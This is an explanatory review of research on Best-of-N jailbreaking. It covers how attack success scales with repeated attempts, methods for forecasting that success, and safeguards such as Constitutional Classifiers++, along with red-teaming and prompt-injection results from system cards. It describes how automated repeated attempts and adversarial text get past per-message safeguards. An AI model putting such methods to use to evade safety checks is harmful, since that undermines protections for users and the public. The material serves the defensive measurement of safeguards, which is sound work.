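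By their own figures, about 3.4% of the augmented prompts had jailbroken Llama 3 8B. If the evaluator let through 0.2% of those in a live attack, roughly one attempt in 15,000 would succeed. That is a large improvement, but 15,000 is the same order of magnitude as the 10,000 attempts per request in the original study. It is also an average, so easier requests would succeed in fewer attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a repeat attacker still succeeded on 12 of 100 requests against a safeguard that stopped 99.8% of single attempts on one model, and on 10 of 100 against another safeguard that stopped 95.6%.

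Armstrong and colleagues tested for false refusals with 250 ordinary prompts. The Claude evaluator blocked none of them, and the Llama evaluator blocked one, a question about meeting women. The test is too small to rule out a few wrong refusals per thousand messages, which would be a nuisance on a service with millions of users. It is also weak evidence of how the evaluators would handle borderline prompts, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Running an evaluator five or 25 times on every message also takes more computing power, although the group found that about 12 runs were enough for Llama.

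### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers for a narrower purpose, to stop universal jailbreaks that would help someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

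Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor to Constitutional Classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Perez and Sharma, from the Best-of-N study, also worked on the paper. The first version examined prompts and replies separately, so it could miss a reply in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. The new version judges each reply in the context of the conversation. To save computing power, a very lightweight classifier that reads the model's internal representations checks every exchange, and only suspicious ones go on to a more compute-intensive check. The whole system adds about 1% to the computing power required. Anthropic ran it in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and puts its refusal rate on harmless queries at 0.05%.

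The company also had red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, look for a single strategy that would produce detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. Over more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of their attacks got answers to all eight at that standard.

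Anthropic calls this the most robust system it has tested, but red-teamers found too few vulnerabilities for a firm comparison. They found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the version just before it. At the earlier rate, one would expect one or two in 198,000 attempts, so the result is weak evidence of any improvement. The evidence for lower cost and fewer false refusals is much stronger. The result also depends on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the previous version, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

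The red-teaming also didn't test Best-of-N, which needs only one successful reply to one question. Hughes predicted in 2024 that classifiers on inputs and outputs would greatly slow the rise in success rate with repeated attempts, but the red-teaming results don't measure that rise.

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because an automated attack can eventually get past a safeguard that judges each exchange separately. Best-of-N should be fairly easy to spot this way, since it sends hundreds or thousands of garbled versions of the same question. An attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts, but that takes more money and effort than automating them from one.

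### Repeated attempts in 2026 system cards

Developers have begun to publish some results by number of attempts in their system cards, the documents that report a model's safety tests. VentureBeat reported such figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. They cover prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

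Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, so these numbers can't be compared with those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they show that repeated attempts still made attacks much more likely to succeed against a leading model in early 2026, and that the risk depended heavily on where the model was working. Later models may be more resistant. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

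Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) states that the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This finding covers only the worst failures and does not measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds. Because the model had become more capable, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to leave a wider safety margin, expecting them to keep blocking some harmless requests.

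These classifiers now affect who can use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

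## How attack success grows with the number of attempts: analyses from 2024 to 2026

Testing a model with 10,000 attempts per request is slow and costly, so Hughes and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict the attack success rate (ASR) after many attempts from the results of a few. For most models, their measurements lay close to the curve

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts per request, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, and on logarithmic axes a sets the height of the straight line and b its steepness. When most requests have succeeded, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share that still fail, so the formula describes how fast the remaining failures disappear.

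To test the formula's forecasts, the team fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after all 7,200 or 10,000. The predictions missed by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio, or 4.6 overall. They were accurate for models with low final success rates and consistently too low for models with high ones. On GPT-4o, the measurements also curved slightly below the straight line, which means failures declined faster than a power law predicts.

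Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Six of the ten authors had worked on the Best-of-N study. The paper's fitted curve for text attacks on GPT-4o gives a success rate of 55% after 100 attempts and 91% after 10,000, close to the measured 50% and 89%.

Hughes and colleagues described the steepness as consistent across many models, but the later fits for text range from b = 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to b = 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. To halve −log(ASR), an attacker needs about 15 times as many attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro and about four times as many on GPT-4o mini.

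### Why the average follows a power law

A power law is surprising because success on any single request should grow much faster. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all N attempts fail is then (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. If p is 1%, the chance of failure is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Under a power law with b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the failure rate.

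Schaeffer and colleagues checked the single-request formula against the Best-of-N data and data from *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues that found the same kind of power law when language models repeatedly attempted mathematics problems. Failure on each request or problem did fall exponentially, while the average over all of them followed a power law.

This happens because requests differ in p, and many have a very small p. After N attempts, most requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded and most with p well below 1/N have not. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N, and how fast it falls depends on how many such requests there are.

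Schaeffer and colleagues made this exact with a theorem. Let f(p) be the density of requests at each value of p. If f(p) is approximately Cp^(b−1) near p = 0, for some positive constants C and b, then for large N

−log(ASR) ≈ CΓ(b)N^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a number once b is fixed. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in N implies a density of this form near zero. The exponent b depends only on the hardest requests, however the easier ones are distributed.

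The simplest example is a test set in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The density is then 1 everywhere, so b = 1. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^N from 0 to 1, which equals exactly 1/(N + 1). The table compares this test set with one in which every request has p = 1%.

| Attempts per request | Failure rate if p is 1% for every request | Failure rate if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
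|---|---|---|
| 9 | 91% | 10% |
| 99 | 37% | 1% |
| 999 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

At first, the attacker does far better on the evenly spread set, because most of the requests in it are easy. By 999 attempts, the attacker does better on the other set, because a few requests in the evenly spread set have a p far below 1%. The exponents fitted to real models are below 1, which means the density rises towards p = 0 and very hard requests are more common than in the evenly spread set.

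The theorem also explains why failures on Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law would predict. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack succeeded on every request to this model within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average decline. They presumably counted successes before the hand-checking, since Hughes and colleagues report a final success rate of 94% for a Llama model of this size.

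The evidence is stronger for mathematics than for jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, which gives a good estimate of p. The Best-of-N program sent attempts in batches of 60 and stopped when one succeeded, so its estimates of p are rougher. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this a minor correction, though they suspect it is why two ways of estimating b agreed less well on the jailbreak data.

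The theorem also does not explain why p is distributed this way. The paper suggests that people who build test sets aim for a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat power law. If so, the exponent b depends partly on the test set, and could differ for the same model on a different collection of harmful requests.

### What a safeguard does to the curve

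Suppose a safeguard makes every attempt ten times less likely to succeed. When p is small, 10N attempts at probability p/10 are about as likely to all fail as N attempts at probability p, so the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same success rate. Because b is unchanged, the line on a logarithmic plot moves up but keeps the same slope.

For GPT-4o, the fitted curve implies that this safeguard would cut the success rate after 10,000 attempts from 91% to 79%, the rate an attacker would reach after 1,000 attempts without it. A test with one attempt per request would show a tenfold improvement. Both results are correct, but the first is more relevant when an attacker can automate the attempts.

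A safeguard changes b only if it reduces p by a larger factor on hard requests than on easy ones. Squaring each p, for instance, would turn a one-in-ten chance into one in 100 and a one-in-1,000 chance into one in a million, which would halve b. Hughes wrote in a forum reply that circuit breaking seemed to change the slope somewhat, which suggests that it did more than divide every p by the same number. If a safeguard reduced p to exactly zero for some requests, the success rate would level off below 100% no matter how many attempts the attacker made.

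The same formula shows why small grading errors matter in these experiments. Suppose an automatic grader wrongly marks one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one false success on a request is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or 63%. If an attack actually succeeded on half of the requests, as it did with text on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the measured success rate would be about 82%. These errors can also distort the shape of the curve, because even a request on which the attack can never succeed would appear to have a p of at least 0.01%.

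### Forecasting from fewer attempts

If the hardest requests determine the curve, a forecast needs a good estimate of how many there are, but a small experiment gives little direct information about them. A request that fails 100 times in a row might have a success probability per attempt, p, of one in 200 or one in a million. The simplest forecast puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gives every such request zero chance of success and makes the predicted success rate too low.

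Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a smooth distribution to the estimates of p and calculated the curve from that distribution. On artificial data with a known b, their estimate of b had about a tenth of the error of a straight-line fit.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues identified flaws in both methods. Kazdan, Schaeffer and Koyejo were authors of both papers, so they were partly criticizing their own work. Fitting a straight line treats the success rates at different values of N as independent and equally precise, although they all come from the same attempts and some are much noisier than others. The earlier distribution fit sorted the estimates of p into bins in a way that exaggerated the number of very hard problems, so it underestimated success at large N.

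Their replacement uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that behaves like a power of p near zero. They fit it to the number of successes and attempts on each problem (a beta-binomial fit), so a problem with no successes is evidence that p is small, not that it is zero. They also sample adaptively, giving each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because extra attempts on easy problems add almost nothing to the forecast.

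They tested the method on jailbreak, mathematics and programming data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. In one comparison, each method could use only 10,000 attempts in total, an average of 50 to 100 per problem. The new method came closest to the true curve on all three kinds of data. On the mathematics problems, it had the lowest mean squared error at almost every budget and number of attempts. The group could not easily separate the benefit of adaptive sampling from the benefit of the better fit, except on artificial data.

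The straight-line method did especially badly and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. However, Kazdan and colleagues write its equation as a power law for the success rate itself. The Best-of-N formula is a power law for −log(ASR) and cannot predict a success rate above 100%, so this result does not discredit the original study's forecasts.

In January 2026, Feng, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Rochester also chose the beta-binomial fit in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their preferred version starts from the failure rate measured at 100 attempts and uses the fitted distribution only to predict how much further it will fall. Across 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two graders, tested on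 the 159 requests from the Best-of-N study, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast that uses observed success rates.

The largest error was on GPT-4.1 mini, where the forecast success rate was 82.5% but the random text changes from the Best-of-N study succeeded on 88.6% of requests. Like the original Best-of-N text forecasts, these forecasts covered only a tenfold increase in attempts.

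Feng and colleagues also found that the number of attempts can change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1 mini, adversarial suffixes written by a trained model did better than random text changes on the first attempt. The random changes had overtaken the suffixes by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the suffixes. A developer who ranked the attacks by a single attempt would therefore have underestimated the random changes.

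In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to predict the highest p among a large number of different prompts. A developer may test a thousand prompts before release and then serve billions, a few of which could be far more dangerous than any in the test. The group measured p for each prompt in a small sample and extrapolated from how quickly the ten highest values rose.

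Their main test used generated prompts asking for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For most of these tests they measured the probability of a particular harmful answer, which takes less work than grading many replies but only approximates the real risk.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which assumed that a transformed version of p follows a normal distribution, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates worse than overestimates because underestimates give developers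 false confidence.

These errors can't be ranked against one another because the two studies predicted different quantities. Feng and colleagues predicted an average over a fixed set of requests, which changes smoothly as attempts increase. Jones and colleagues predicted an extreme value, which can depend on a single unusual prompt.

### Disagreement over the power law

Two papers from 2026 question whether the power law holds at all. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that it can give way to exponential growth when the attack is stronger. They compared plain harmful requests with requests that had optimised adversarial text added, including text from the 2023 suffix method. (They call this prompt injection, but it involves no hidden instructions.) On Llama and OLMo models, failures on plain requests fell roughly as a power law.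 With the added text, they fell as

CN^(−b)e^(−μN)

where the last factor is an exponential that eventually dominates if μ is above zero.

Halder and colleagues' explanation extends the theorem about small p. If p is arbitrarily close to zero for some requests, μ is zero and the power law continues indefinitely. If the attack is strong enough to raise p above some minimum for every request, even the hardest ones succeed at an exponential rate. This matches the account of Llama 3 8B in the Best-of-N data. They also report that a stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law under attack, while the small Llama-3.2-3B did not.

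Biroli, a physicist at the University of Chicago, goes further in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) and argues that the exponent was never fixed. Biroli proposes that p varies between requests approximately log-normally, meaning that log p roughly follows a bell curve. Very small values of p would then be rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent would rise slowly as N grows and the supposedly straight line would curve gently.

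The best evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which Biroli attacked with 10,000 variations of each of 400 requests. The measured exponent rose steadily from 0.33 at around 30 attempts to 0.89 at around 3,000. With a stricter grader, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65. No single request accounted for more than half of the remaining failures in this range, so one unusually hard request can't explain the rise.

According to Biroli, the growth later becomes exponential because of the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, the one with the smallest p. Once N is well above 1/p for that request, it accounts for nearly all the remaining failure, and failure on a single request falls exponentially with N. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests, it became exponential earlier for smaller subsets, as expected under this explanation.

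Both explanations of the exponential phase depend on the smallest p, that of the hardest request. A stronger attack raises that p, so it succeeds on the hardest request in a finite set after fewer attempts, and the exponential phase begins within the range of the experiment. The explanations differ on whether a much larger test set would contain still harder requests and so delay the exponential phase. Biroli did not rerun Halder and colleagues' experiments and describes the reported change to an exponential phase only as consistent with a finite test set.

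Biroli also fitted each method to at most 100 variations and used it to predict the failure rate for up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the new formula's predictions were off by an average factor of at most about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' beta distribution was off by a factor of up to about two, and an ordinary power law by a factor of between 1.4 and 20, depending on the model and grader. On a second set of requests with stricter grading, all three methods did about equally well, because many requests never succeeded and the failure rate barely changed.

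These results may not apply directly to commercial chatbots. Biroli tested five open models with three to nine billion parameters, and ran the 10,000-variation attacks on only two of them. Most of the variations added random noise to the vectors that represent words inside the model, which requires white-box access. Biroli tested the character changes used in Best-of-N on only one model, with 100 requests and 100 variations of each. The overall form of the formula held, but 100 variations are too few to show how the exponent behaves at large N.

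Grading errors are another problem. Biroli checked a sample of replies by hand and found that only 14% of those the main automatic grader flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the stricter grader flagged. The curve for the smaller Qwen model turned exponential after about 100 attempts with the main grader, but had not clearly done so by 10,000 with the stricter one. Nearly all the successes the main grader counted on the hardest requests were false positives, so the early change in this model's curve came largely from grading errors.

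The rising exponent is better supported because it appeared with both graders. It would also help explain why the original Best-of-N forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. If failures disappear faster as attempts accumulate, a power law fitted to the first 1,000 attempts will underestimate an attacker's success rate after 10,000.
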